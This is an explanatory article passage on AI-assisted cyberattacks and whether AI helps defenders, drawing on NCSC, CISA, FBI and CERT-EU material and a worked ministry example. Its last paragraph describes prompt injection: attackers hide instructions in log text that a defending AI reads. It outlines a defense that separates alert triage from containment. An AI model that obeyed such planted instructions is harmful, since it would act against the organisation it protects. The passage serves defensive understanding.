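The NCSC, which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, makes the strongest case for basic security. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness, and that it thinks established good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks. CISA, which like the NCSC has no product to sell, also writes that the AI tools do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

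The published Vapor Panda intrusions support this view, since all three relied on mistakes with known fixes. The Dutch institute's case fits less well because it involved two previously unknown flaws, though narrow permissions might have limited what the attacker could do next.

Good practice also has to be followed on almost every system. Suppose a large ministry has 200 systems on the internet and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious mistake. A human attacker who has time to examine only ten of them has about a 10 percent chance of finding one. Agents that examine all 200 have about an 87 percent chance, if the mistakes are independent. The NCSC's advice is right about what prevents attacks, but few organizations could keep their error rate low enough to make 200 systems safe.

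Security companies conclude that defenders need AI too. Cisco Talos, whose parent company sells security products, warns that people may be unable to identify, assess and stop such an attack in time, and calls AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. Huntress, which published the traces described above, sells an AI that investigates alerts alongside its analysts. Check Point sells "agentic" network security, and CrowdStrike extended its threat-hunting service to AI the day after its Vapor Panda report. Still, in the ministry's example, software that cut the review from four hours to a few minutes would make a large difference.

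There is good evidence from outside these companies that AI can find weaknesses before attackers do. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours. Each task cost about $152 on average. The FBI also recommends regular automated testing, because a yearly test by people mostly measures how well an organization withstands attackers working at human speed.

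AI is less proven at stopping an attack in progress. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker loses very little if its agent crashes the permit portal, but if a defending agent crashes it, boat owners can't get permits and the head of the permit office will want to know who allowed it.

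Attackers can also deceive a defending agent, because it has to read logs that contain text they wrote, such as file names and user agents. The FBI warns that hidden instructions in outside material can trick an organization's own AI tools, and it wants any system that reads such material to need a person's approval before changing settings. The FBI also advises containing attacks automatically, which is hard to combine with that approval requirement if the same AI reads the logs and contains the attacks. The ministry can separate the two jobs by having an AI sort alerts and explain them to the analyst, while a fixed rule suspends an account that starts changing administrators' roles. Hidden instructions can't stop the rule from acting because it doesn't use a language model.
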